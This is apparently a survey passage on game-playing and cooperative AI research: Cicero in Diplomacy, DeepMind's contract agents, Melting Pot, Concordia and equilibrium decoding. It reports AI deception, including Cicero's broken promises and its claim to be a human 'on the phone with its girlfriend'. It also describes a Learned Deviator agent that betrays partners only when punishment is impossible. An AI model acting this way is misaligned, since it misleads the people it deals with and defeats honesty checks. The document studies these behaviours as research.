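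Cicero's language model has 2.7 billion parameters, small by later standards. Meta trained it on text from the internet and then on nearly 13 million messages from about 40,000 games on the website webDiplomacy.net. The team trained it to write each message from an "intent", a list of moves planned for the sender and the recipient, so that its messages would reflect what Cicero was about to do and not just sound like a Diplomacy player's. For example, given a plan to move into Bulgaria with the other player's help, it might write a message requesting support for that move.

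Training it this way required an intent for every human message in the data, but the data included none. Players' later moves were a poor substitute, because some players were lying and others changed their minds later in the turn. The team trained a second model to predict moves from conversation, using only exchanges that seemed truthful. For each message, they gave this model the conversation up to that message, plus an invented reply in which the two players agreed. On a small test set, the resulting intents matched the content of the messages 97 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for a simpler method.

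During a game, Cicero repeats the following steps:

1. For each other player, it runs piKL on that player and itself, using a human model that takes their conversation into account. This gives a prediction of what the player will do.
2. It picks its own best moves against those predictions, with a small penalty for moves that a person would be unlikely to make after the same conversations.
3. It picks moves to suggest to the person it is writing to. They must be moves that the person might plausibly make, and among those it takes the ones that help Cicero most.
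4. The language model writes a message based on both sets of moves, and the filters accept or reject it.
5. Whenever Cicero sends or receives a message, it plans again. At the end of the turn it plays its latest plan.

The planning module's predictions depend heavily on what people write. In one position, Cicero, playing France, offered to end a long fight with England. If England agreed, Cicero predicted with 85 percent probability that England would retreat, and it pulled back its own fleet. If England replied with hostility, Cicero predicted an attack with about 90 percent probability and kept its armies on the coast. If England agreed but also asked Cicero to abandon two provinces, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept the armies where they were.

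Expert players compared messages in 126 positions. They judged 83 percent of messages consistent with Cicero's plan when the language model received only the board state and the conversation, and 93 percent when it also received the intent. The share they rated notably good rose from 29 to 37 percent.

Many bad messages remained, so Cicero relied on filters. One group of 16 classifiers detects nonsense, and caught 83 percent of it in a test. A second filter removes messages that make the planned moves look less likely. It caught 65 percent of the messages that contradicted the plan, while removing 24 percent of all messages. A third filter estimates how each message would change the other players' behaviour, and drops those that would hurt Cicero. Without this third filter, the language model would sometimes warn a victim of an attack, because it writes from Cicero's real plan.

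### The 2022 league

From 19 August to 13 October 2022, Cicero played 40 games in an online league on webDiplomacy.net, with five minutes of negotiation per turn. It faced 82 people and sent 5,277 messages. Its average score was 25.8 percent, compared with 12.4 percent for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

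The website told its users that it took part in AI research, but nobody told the players that these particular games included an agent until Meta revealed it afterwards. In a chat after one game, a player suspected that one of Cicero's accounts was a bot, but this did not lead the other players to identify it. Bakhtin and colleagues thought the short turns helped Cicero go undetected, since people in a hurry also make odd mistakes.

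### The dispute over honesty

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue to be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Meta had a commercial incentive to say this, but there was also a strategic reason for honesty. Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, said in Vice's *Meta's Board Gaming AI Learned Not to Lie* that Cicero played better when it didn't lie. Good players remember who betrayed them, and a reputation for honesty makes long alliances possible.

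Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, disputed the claim after going through transcripts of Cicero's games. They worked at MIT, the Australian Catholic University and the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. They picked out several exchanges:

- Playing France, Cicero agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea. It then promised England that it would help if anyone invaded the North Sea, and afterwards told Germany that England believed this and they could go ahead.
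- Also as France, it agreed with England to keep a zone free of troops, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England.
- As Austria, it attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the Russian player asked why, it replied that it had expected Russia to attack first.
- After a technical failure took it offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been. It answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

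Park and colleagues published the survey in the journal *Patterns* in 2024, and Park told Courthouse News that Meta's AI had learned to be "a master of deception".

In a Reddit question session in December 2022, Meta's researchers, posting as MetaAI_Official, had already said that Cicero "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents. They wrote that it doesn't always do what it has discussed because it may change its planned moves.

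Meta considers a message honest if it matches the agent's plan at the time of sending. Park and colleagues instead define deception as systematically producing false beliefs in others for some purpose other than the truth, whether or not the system has intentions. An agent could meet Meta's standard with every message while players who trusted it repeatedly lost.

Cicero's design makes it easy to break promises. When it chooses moves, it applies a penalty for departing from the conversation, but the penalty's weight, λ, is only 0.003. Suppose the human model assigns a 95 percent chance to keeping a promise and 5 percent to breaking it. The penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × log(95/5), or about 0.009. If payoffs run from 0 to 1, Cicero breaks the promise whenever doing so raises its expected score by more than about one percentage point. Cicero also doesn't model how its messages affect its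 relationships over the rest of the game, so its planning leaves out much of what a human player would fear about betraying an ally.

Promises about later turns are even less grounded in Cicero's planning. The planner chooses only the current turn's moves, and the future moves in an intent come from a model that imitates people. Cicero had no plan of its own for next year's campaign, so its messages about it described what a person might plan.

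The North Sea exchange is the strongest example for Park and colleagues, who argue that a change of mind can't explain it because the agreement with Germany came first. I think they dismiss that explanation too quickly. Cicero replans after every message, so it could have switched to favouring England and back again, and its filter missed about a third of the messages that contradicted its plan. Their word "premeditated" also implies that some part of Cicero worked out a false message in advance, and the published design has no part that does this. The closest is the filter that drops harmful messages, which conceals an attack by leaving things out.

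Meta's arguments about changing plans don't apply to the girlfriend message, which had nothing to do with plans or alliances. The language model most likely copied the kind of excuse a person would give. The message also misled someone about whether they were talking to a human, which is a lie outside the game.

The transcripts can't show how often any of this happened. Someone who searches thousands of messages for betrayals will find some, as they would with any human player. "Largely honest" is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires counting honest and dishonest messages.

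### Did Cicero win by talk or by tactics?

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) made such a count in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*. They worked at four universities, had funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and used the code and game data Meta had shared. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining seats. Unlike Meta, the researchers told the players that they would face a computer.

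Before players began talking each turn, the humans wrote down the moves they intended to make, and the researchers logged Cicero's planned moves at the same point. The humans also marked every message they sent as true, false or neutral, and every message they received as true or false. A program then translated messages into the moves they referred to. If a player agreed to a move and didn't make it, the program counted a broken commitment. If a player made a move that someone had suggested and they hadn't originally planned, it counted a successful persuasion.

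Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. Its advantage in talking was much harder to find.

| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Human to human | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to human | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

People were about twice as persuasive as Cicero when dealing with other people, and they broke their word more often. They admitted to 273 deliberate lies to Cicero, about 5 percent of their messages to it, and 45 to one another, about 2 percent. Yet they suspected Cicero more, marking 14.4 percent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 percent of those from humans.

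These numbers are evidence against "master of deception", but weaker evidence than the table suggests. When the researchers checked a sample, only about half of the broken commitments that the program had flagged were real. The program also checked only particular moves, so it missed false offers of alliance like those Park and colleagues had collected. The suspicion may be partly due to players knowing who the computer was, since by the end of a game people were good at telling which players were Cicero.

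Wongkamjan and colleagues also tested whether communication helped Cicero win by running 180 games with only copies of Cicero. In each game, four copies were silent and three could send messages. Depending on the game, those three used ordinary English, only messages about moves, or random messages from old games. The most effective kind of communication added an estimated 0.2 supply centres compared with random messages, with a margin of error that included zero, while playing France instead of Russia added 2.8.

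Jonathan May, one of the researchers, concluded that Cicero's strength was knowing what moves to make. "It struggles to be really convincing or duplicitous," May said in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024).

I find May's conclusion plausible, but the experiment doesn't quite establish it. Talk could matter little among identical programs, which already predict one another well, and still matter with people, who may attack a neighbour that never answers. The direct test would put a silent Cicero into games where everyone else talks. A rough comparison is consistent with May's conclusion. Diplodocus averaged 26 to 27 percent against people without any messages, and Cicero averaged 25.8 percent with thousands of them. The players and conditions differed, so this is only weak evidence.

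The finding means that Cicero was less able to manipulate people than the headlines implied, and so less dangerous. It also makes Cicero weaker evidence that an honest agent can out-negotiate people, since Cicero was winning through its moves on the board and its honesty may have been only a small disadvantage.

Meta presented the work as research on cooperation. It released the code in the hope of further progress in cooperation between humans and AI, according to Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates, persuades and cooperates with people*. A commenter on the LessWrong post *On the Diplomacy AI* complained that the word "cooperation" let Meta "sweep the deceptive capability under the rug". I think the project was mainly capabilities research, with one real benefit for safety, which was that the release let outsiders check the company's claim about its agent's honesty, and some did. DeepMind researchers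 dealt with broken promises differently, by letting Diplomacy agents sign binding contracts, as described in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*.

### General language models at the board

Cicero needed a large collection of human games and years of specialist work. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets any off-the-shelf language model play the full game without either. The software describes the game to the model, which then negotiates and gives orders with no extra training. Larger models played best, but smaller ones played adequately. The paper also includes case studies of how models persuade one another.

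Other papers tested playing strength without negotiation. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) started with a basic test against passive neutral powers, then put models such as GPT-4o and o1 into games with two to five agents. *DipLLM* (2025) fine-tuned a language model for no-press Diplomacy. Playing one seat against six copies of an opponent, the resulting agent averaged 23.0 percent across a set of opponents that included Cicero, well above the 14.3 percent expected of an equal player. However, all the agents played without their equilibrium search. Search accounts for much of Cicero's strength, so the result compares the moves the networks choose without search rather than the complete agents. Models have also improved a great deal since these tests.

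General models are harder to check for honesty than Cicero in one respect, because a language model playing from a prompt has no separate planner. Cicero's plan is a list of orders, separate from its messages, so Wongkamjan and colleagues could log the plan and compare it with the messages. To judge whether a general model meant a promise when it made it, a researcher has only its messages, its moves and any reasoning it writes down, which may not accurately describe how it chose.

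## DeepMind's research on cooperation in mixed-motive games

Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy agent, could drop a promise whenever it found a slightly better move. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (2022), Kramár, Eccles and colleagues at DeepMind and the biotechnology company Altos Labs studied what would make Diplomacy agents keep their word. Their agents negotiate through formal contracts instead of English, so a program can tell exactly when an agent breaks one.

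### Contracts between Diplomacy agents

The team started with agents that had learned no-press Diplomacy first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning, and gave them two ways to negotiate. In both, a contract limits the orders that two players may give and covers only the coming turn.

Under the Mutual Proposal protocol, the only contract players can propose is peace. Two players at peace may not attack each other's units, enter or hold each other's supply centres, or help anyone else do so. The contract takes effect only if both players propose it.

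Under the Propose-Choose protocol, a contract lists the exact orders for every unit the two players control. Each player may offer each rival one contract, and then picks one of the contracts it has offered or received. Two players have a deal only if they pick the same contract, so a player who offers lopsided terms will probably lose the partner to someone else.

An agent compares contracts by simulating the next turn many times and estimating each side's chance of winning. It then looks for the contract that comes closest to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. Suppose one contract would raise the players' chances of winning by 6 and 1 percentage points, and another would raise both by 3. The products are 6 and 9, so the agent prefers the second contract, although the first adds more in total.

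Kramár and colleagues mixed negotiating agents with silent ones that were otherwise the same, and ran 10,000 games for each mix. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as silent agents when contracts listed exact orders, and up to 1.56 times as often with peace contracts.

### Breaking and punishing

In those games the agents had to honour their contracts, but the rules of Diplomacy don't enforce promises. The team therefore built agents that could break their contracts. A Simple Deviator signs contracts and then plays as if it hadn't. A Conditional Deviator assumes that its partner will keep the contract and searches for the move that best exploits this. Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

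The researchers tried two defences. Binary Negotiators refuse all further deals with an agent that has broken a contract. This greatly reduced the advantage gained by cheating. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to make the cheat lose. For the rest of the game, they score each move by their own chance of winning minus the cheat's.

Suppose a Conditional Deviator has cheated a Sanctioning Agent, which must now choose between two moves. The first would give the Sanctioning Agent a 12 percent chance of winning and the deviator 30 percent, while the second would give them 10 and 20 percent. The Sanctioning Agent scores each move by subtracting the deviator's chance from its own. The scores are −18 and −10, so it picks the second move, which lowers its own chance by two percentage points and the deviator's by ten. When Sanctioning Agents outnumbered Conditional Deviators, the deviators won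 much less often than the agents they were cheating.

The Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues tuned both thresholds so that the agent would win as often as possible against six Sanctioning Agents.

| Learned Deviator against six Sanctioning Agents | Peace contracts | Exact-order contracts |
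|---|---|---|
| Contracts kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Extra wins relative to a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Average turn of betrayal, in games with one | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of those games, in turns | 101 | 110 |
| Share of those games that it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

Cheating had doubled or tripled an agent's wins, but punishment cut that gain to one or two percent. The 53 percent win rate doesn't measure how much betrayal helped, because the agent betrayed others only when they were already weak and it was probably winning anyway.

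The result suggests that counting broken contracts is a poor way to test AI systems for honesty. By that measure, the Learned Deviator would look almost perfectly honest, even though it saves betrayal for when nobody can punish it. A useful test would have to include situations where an agent can profit from cheating without being punished.

The defence also depends on agents being willing to punish cheaters, even though each Sanctioning Agent would do better if the others did the punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. Agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start to cheat. The agents in these games could also detect cheating perfectly, which is much harder to do in English, as Wongkamjan and colleagues found with Cicero's messages.

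### Social dilemmas that unfold over time

Even with its contracts, Diplomacy gives players a clear moment to keep or break a promise. Overfishing and reckless driving, by contrast, happen through many small actions, none of which is labelled "defect". *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), by Leibo, Zambaldi and three colleagues, all at DeepMind, proposed a way to study such cases.

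They began with the usual definition of a social dilemma for two players. Let R be the payoff to each when both cooperate and P the payoff to each when both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The game is a social dilemma if

R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either T > R or P > S.

The first three conditions make cooperation the better outcome for the pair. The last gives players a reason to defect, which is greed if T > R and fear if P > S. The prisoner's dilemma described earlier has R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and T = 5, so it meets every condition and includes both greed and fear.

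In a sequential social dilemma, cooperation and defection are patterns of behavior that agents have to learn. In Gathering, one of the team's two test games, two players collect apples that grow back after a while. Each can fire a beam at the other, and a player who takes two hits leaves the game for a set time. Firing earns nothing directly, but it can temporarily remove a competitor.

The agents learned to fire often when apples were scarce or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less when apples were plentiful. To check that the game was a social dilemma, the researchers took peaceful agents from the plentiful settings and aggressive ones from the scarce settings, played them against each other in every combination, and used the average rewards as the payoffs R, P, S and T. When these payoffs met the conditions for a social dilemma, the game was usually a prisoner's dilemma.

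In the other game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase one prey and earn more if both are near when one catches it. Some versions of Wolfpack also produced a prisoner's dilemma, so the two games would look the same in a payoff table. But larger neural networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Aiming at a moving rival is harder than picking apples, and hunting together is harder than hunting alone. The larger network was better at the harder skill in each game. More capable agents may therefore cooperate more or less, depending on whether cooperation or aggression takes more skill.

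Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games, whereas in the standard theory of repeated games, players who care more about the future find it easier to cooperate. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting a rival benefits the shooter only later, when it has the apples to itself.

### Melting Pot

In these experiments, agents played with the same kind of partner they had learned with. DeepMind's laser-tag work had already shown how badly agents can do with players they had not trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) turned that problem into a standard test. All the researchers worked at DeepMind except one, who was at Google Brain.

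Melting Pot separates a game's world and rules, called the substrate, from the other players in it. Developers may train their agents on a substrate for as long as they like. At test time, the agents meet a background population of bots they have never played with. The first version had 21 substrates and about 85 test scenarios, of three types:

- In visitor mode, the bots are in the majority, so a newcomer has to work out their conventions and fit in.
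- In resident mode, the tested agents are in the majority and must cope with a few strangers.
- In universalization mode, copies of one agent fill every place, which shows what would happen if everyone behaved like that.

The researchers compared ordinary agents, which maximised their own reward, with "prosocial" versions that shared rewards during training. The prosocial agents did worse overall. They had met only cooperators in training, so they never learned to protect themselves from defectors. But in Clean Up, a game where someone must stop picking berries to clean a polluted river, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random play.

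Melting Pot's main score counts only the rewards of the agents under test, so an agent can score well by taking from the unfamiliar bots it plays with. Leibo and colleagues suggested also measuring what happens to the bots, and connected this to AI safety research on harmful side effects. The bots usually fared better with the prosocial agents. A developer who used only the main score would often choose agents that leave others worse off.

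Gemp and colleagues described a possible way to make agents that are neither selfish nor gullible. In other experiments, DeepMind researchers gave agents different degrees of concern for one another's rewards and trained them in mixed groups. These agents seemed to cope better with new situations than agents trained in uniform groups.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) added games in which players have different roles. The revised suite has 50 substrates and more than 256 scenarios, according to *marl-jax* (2023), a paper on software for training agents.

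### Concordia and its contest

Melting Pot's agents move around a grid and can't talk. Concordia, a free software library from 2023, instead lets language model agents interact in ordinary English. Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues modelled it on tabletop role-playing games, as they describe in *Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (2023). They worked at Google DeepMind, Google Research, the University of Toronto and the Technion in Israel.

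Each agent writes a description of the action it is attempting. A separate program called the Game Master, which also uses a language model, determines what happens and sends each agent a description of what it can observe. The Game Master also tracks facts such as how much money each agent has, and can stop an agent from spending more than that.

A typical Concordia agent retrieves relevant memories and asks a language model three questions: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does such a person do here? The questions come from the political scientists James March and Johan Olsen, who argued that people usually choose actions this way. Concordia's agents don't have to maximise a payoff, so an agent may keep a promise because someone like it would, without working out whether breaking it would bring a higher payoff.

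Vezhnevets and colleagues warned that researchers had no agreed way to judge whether results from simulated people apply to real ones. This matters for a simulated election, one of their examples, but less when researchers are testing the language model agents themselves, as in a public contest in 2024.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity, ran the Concordia contest with researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities. DeepMind sponsored $33,000 in computing support for contestants, according to the foundation's *Concordia Contest*. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The contest had 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted agents.

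Every agent used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so teams with more money couldn't buy a better one. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as memory and planning steps. They developed their agents in five settings:

- Friends choose which pub to visit, with different favourites and unexpected closures.
- Fruit merchants haggle over prices.
- Workers decide whether to strike for higher wages or keep earning while others strike.
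- Two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- Reality show contestants play a series of games such as the prisoner's dilemma, with time to talk before each one.

The organisers then tested the agents on 14 new scenarios, with different places, times and partners. They made some partners uncooperative to see whether the agents would let themselves be exploited. The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents did significantly better than a baseline called the rational agent.

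Before the contest, the organisers labelled each setting with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where agents needed to persuade, negotiate, coordinate, follow conventions or discourage antisocial behaviour. The top agents differed from the baseline mainly in their skill at persuasion, while the lowest scorers were weak at discouraging antisocial behaviour.

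These estimates are rough. Four of the five settings had the persuasion label, so the figure for persuasion depends heavily on how those four compare with haggling. Several participants also said their agents had scored much higher during development, which suggests they had tailored the agents too closely to the practice scenarios. Gemma 2 sometimes failed to produce a meaningful answer. It was a small model even in 2024, so the average score is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

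Persuasion is important in the contest, which complicates its value for safety. An agent could score higher by getting better at winning people over to a compromise or at talking them into a bad deal, and researchers couldn't tell which from the score.

### The cooperative AI agenda

The contest grew out of a programme that began with Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Allan Dafoe was then at Oxford University, and the seven others, including Leibo, were at DeepMind. They argued that AI research had concentrated on making individual systems intelligent and should also help people and machines find ways to benefit one another. They listed four things that cooperation needs, and used self-driving cars to illustrate each:

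- **Understanding** what others want, believe and can do. A car should recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone may not have seen it.
- **Communication**, including when the other side has a reason to lie. A car could warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.
- **Commitment**, so that others can rely on a promise. One driver may let another into a lane only if the other will keep moving across it.
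- **Institutions**, from informal norms to courts. A city could set congestion charges that leave its drivers better off overall.

The Diplomacy study examined two of these together, commitments in the form of contracts and an informal institution of punishment that makes the commitments believable. Yoram Bachrach, Kevin McKee and Thore Graepel worked on both papers. Gemp and colleagues reported a similar result from simple models of economic competition, where learning agents failed to find profitable alliances until they could sign contracts with one another.

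Dafoe and colleagues listed cooperation as a research aim alongside safety, fairness and interpretability, and didn't want the term to become a synonym for aligned or trustworthy AI. They said they aimed to improve joint welfare, a broader goal than preventing serious harm from AI. They also warned that cooperative skills can help a group exclude or coerce outsiders. Critics of cooperation research have since raised the same objection.

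Four of the eight, joined by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, made the case to a wider audience in a *Nature* commentary in May 2021. The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation. According to the foundation's founding statement, the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, committed $15 million to it. An early version of the foundation's website listed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as a prospective trustee, along with Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield.

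DeepMind did not provide the Cooperative AI Foundation's founding money, but the two have always been closely linked. The Foundation's website lists Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, and Graepel as trustees, and Leibo and Edward Hughes as advisers. The funding policy on the site goes further than the 2020 agenda. The Foundation wants to support skills that raise welfare in many settings, and to advance them faster than skills equally useful for deception or threats.

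### Work since 2025

DeepMind staff still work on several parts of the agenda, notably norms and institutions. In December 2024, Leibo and colleagues published *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, which develops the idea behind Concordia's three questions. The paper credits Hadfield, who now chairs the Cooperative AI Foundation's board, as critical to most of its ideas. In August 2025, DeepMind's Raphael Köster gave a seminar for the Foundation on using neural networks to model how people respond to rules, so that designers can choose better rules.

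An approach based on appropriateness avoids one weakness of the Diplomacy agents, which kept contracts only while cheating gained them nothing. But it depends on which norms an agent has learned. People break promises, and a language model trained on their writing has learned when they tend to do it. Experiments like those on the Learned Deviator could test whether such an agent would stay honest when cheating is safe and would benefit it.

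Researchers still use DeepMind's test environments. DeepMind released a second version of Concordia in August 2025, and Vezhnevets and Leibo presented it in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Google DeepMind Releases Concordia Library v2.0*. In 2026, the United Nations University released the source code for a tool that lets people build Concordia simulations without programming. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt sequential social dilemmas in faster software, so researchers need less computing power to train agents on them. King's College London led that project, and Leibo was the only DeepMind author.

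Graepel returned to DeepMind in 2025 to lead a team on "post-AGI futures", the world after AI matches people at most tasks (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). In June 2026, DeepMind and the Foundation also worked together on the $10 million call for multi-agent safety research, which gave the cooperation researchers an explicit safety programme to contribute to.

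## Using equilibrium solvers to choose what a language model says

Cicero used equilibrium search to choose its moves and a language model to write messages about them. Since 2023, researchers have also used equilibrium search to choose the text itself. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, and a procedure called decoding turns those probabilities into text. Ordinary decoding favours likely words, but the resulting sentence can still be false.

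### The consensus game

A user can ask a language model a factual question, or can suggest an answer and ask whether it is correct. These two methods often give conflicting results. Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, tested two of Meta's LLaMA models on four sets of questions and found that the methods disagreed 46 to 69 percent of the time.

In *The Consensus Game*, Jacob, Shen and colleagues (2023) tried to reconcile the two methods by making them players in a game. They worked at MIT and the MIT-IBM AI Lab rather than on a big technology company's game theory team, but they borrowed their algorithm from Meta's Diplomacy research. Three of the four researchers had co-written the paper on piKL, the algorithm that kept Meta's agents close to human play.

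The players are a generator and a discriminator, both of them the same language model with different prompts. Suppose the question asks for Barack Obama's birthplace, and the candidate answers are Honolulu and Nairobi. The game then goes as follows:

1. A coin toss picks a label, "correct" or "incorrect", which only the generator sees.
2. The generator sends one of the candidate answers.
3. The discriminator sees the answer and guesses the label.
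4. Both players get 1 if the guess is right and 0 if it is wrong.

Ideally, the generator sends Honolulu for "correct" and Nairobi for "incorrect", and the discriminator reads the answers that way. Both players then get 1 every time, so neither can gain by changing strategy. But they also get 1 every time if they both treat Nairobi as correct and Honolulu as incorrect, because the payoffs reward agreement whether or not the answer is true.

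The game also has useless equilibria. If the generator picks answers at random and the discriminator guesses at random, each gets ½ on average. Neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, because the discriminator can't infer anything from random answers and the generator can't influence random guesses.

Jacob and colleagues therefore added a KL penalty for moving away from what the language model believed before the game. Take the rounds where the label is "correct". Let π(y) be the probability that the generator sends answer y, π₁(y) its starting value, and D(y) the probability that the discriminator calls y correct. The generator chooses π to maximise

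½ Σ π(y) D(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₁(y))

The factor of ½ is there because the coin lands on "correct" half the time, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The discriminator has a matching penalty.

This removes the Nairobi equilibrium only if the model initially gives Honolulu a high enough probability. If λ is 0.1 and both players start with 90 percent probability on the right labels, the swapped arrangement is no longer an equilibrium, because each player does better by moving back towards its initial probabilities. If they start at 60 percent, the swap is still an equilibrium, but the players don't reach it because their slight initial preferences for Honolulu reinforce each other.

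### A worked example

The players repeat the game many times and adjust their strategies. Let Q(y) be half of the discriminator's average D(y) over the rounds so far. After t rounds, the generator's new probability for y is proportional to

exp{ [Q(y) + λ log π₁(y)] / [1/(ηt) + λ] }

where η is a learning rate. The discriminator uses the same rule with the roles reversed. At first 1/(ηt) is large, which keeps the strategy close to an even split. As t grows it shrinks towards zero, leaving

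π(y) ∝ π₁(y) e^(Q(y)/λ)

This is the formula that piKL used in Diplomacy.

Suppose the generator starts with a probability of 0.4 for Honolulu and 0.6 for Nairobi, and the discriminator calls them correct with probability 0.8 and 0.3. Hold the discriminator fixed and set λ to 0.1. Q is then 0.4 for Honolulu and 0.15 for Nairobi, so the two answers have these weights:

- Honolulu: 0.4 × e^(0.4/0.1) = 0.4 × 54.6 = 21.8
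- Nairobi: 0.6 × e^(0.15/0.1) = 0.6 × 4.48 = 2.7

Honolulu's share is 21.8/24.5, or about 0.89. The generator initially gave Nairobi a slightly higher probability than Honolulu, but the discriminator gave Honolulu a larger advantage. With η at 0.1, as in the experiments, Honolulu's probability is 0.51 after the first round, 0.74 after 100 rounds and 0.89 after 5,000. In the full game, the discriminator also shifts towards the answers to which the generator gives higher probability.

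If the discriminator had instead given 0.3 to Honolulu and 0.8 to Nairobi, the same calculation would put 0.95 on Nairobi. The penalty keeps the players close to the model's initial probabilities, so when both ways of asking the model favour a false answer, the game raises the probability of that answer.

### What the game added

Jacob and colleagues call the method equilibrium-ranking because it ranks candidate answers by the players' final strategies. They ran 5,000 rounds per question, which took about a fifth of a second at roughly 40 microseconds per round. The rounds need no further calls to the language model.

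Before the game starts, the method also rescales the generator's probabilities. It prompts the model once for a correct answer and once for an incorrect one, then lowers the probability of answers that are likely under both prompts. The table shows how much this step achieves without the game. The scores are percentages for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model.

| Test | Generator | Rescaled generator, no game | Discriminator, no game | Discriminator after the game |
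|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High (reading) | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 33.1 | 34.6 | 39.1 | 38.6 |
| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

On ARC-Challenge, equilibrium-ranking beat the ordinary generator by 9.5 points, but rescaling alone accounts for 7.4 of them. On RACE-High, rescaling accounts for 11 of the 14.9 points gained. The game accounts for a larger share of the gain on MMLU, where no other method helped.

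With equilibrium-ranking, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 58.3 percent on ARC-Challenge, higher than the published scores of a LLaMA model nine times its size (56.0) and Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM (53.0). The larger models were tested without the method, so the result doesn't show that a small model contains as much knowledge as a large one.

TruthfulQA, the test most relevant to honesty, has over 800 questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. The model wrote ten answers to each, and equilibrium-ranking picked one. An answer counted as true if its wording was closer to the reference true answers than to the false ones, a crude measure. When equilibrium-ranking used the generator's final strategy instead of the discriminator's, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 39.8 percent, compared with 33.1 for ordinary decoding. But the discriminator alone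 scored 39.1, and the 0.7-point difference is well within the variation between runs. For the smaller model, equilibrium-ranking scored only about one point higher than ordinary decoding's 33.4.

On HHH, a set of about 200 questions about how an assistant should behave, the larger model scored eight points lower after the game than the discriminator alone. Jacob and colleagues raised the score to 70.6 by changing the penalties so that the discriminator stayed close to its starting probabilities while the generator could change freely. So the game worked best on HHH when the generator mostly followed the discriminator.

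Truthfulness was a stated aim of this work, so it has a better claim to be called safety research than DeepMind's equilibrium research had. But the gains were mostly in factual accuracy, which makes a model more capable as well as more truthful.

### Can agreement produce truth?

In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) at UCLA and Berkeley objected that a discriminator rewarded for agreement can gain by approving an answer it would otherwise reject. Their alternative uses several discriminators, built from different language models, and rewards each according to how its verdicts correspond to the others' over a batch of answers.

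Suppose two discriminators judge four answers, and both call the same two correct and the other two incorrect. A 2 × 2 table counting each pair of verdicts has 2 and 2 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its determinant is 2 × 2 − 0 × 0 = 4. If both approve all four answers, the table has a 4 in one corner and zeros elsewhere, so the determinant is 0. The payment is the product of the determinants from two batches, so if both batches give the same table, honest judges get 16 and judges who approve everything get 0.

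Approving everything now scores 0, but it can still be an equilibrium. If all the other discriminators do it, the determinants are 0 whatever the last one says, so it gains nothing by being honest. A version of the Nairobi problem also remains, because if one discriminator reverses all its verdicts, both determinants become −4 and their product is still 16. Chen and colleagues' proof allows for this exception, and their method keeps each discriminator near a truthful starting strategy. As in the consensus game, the truth has to come from the starting beliefs. The proof also assumes that different models' verdicts are independent once the true answer is fixed, which is doubtful because models that learned from much the same text probably share many misconceptions.

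In their tests on three newer models with about 7 billion parameters each, equilibrium-ranking made almost no difference. It scored 77.5 percent on ARC-Challenge, compared with 77.0 for ordinary ranking, and 59.7 on MMLU, compared with 60.0. Their own method scored 87.0 and 70.7. These results come from researchers with a competing method. Also, on GPQA, a hard science test with four options per question, every method scored below the 25 percent expected from guessing, which suggests a problem with the prompts or the scoring. Still, the result fits the idea that the game mainly made up for weaknesses in early models.

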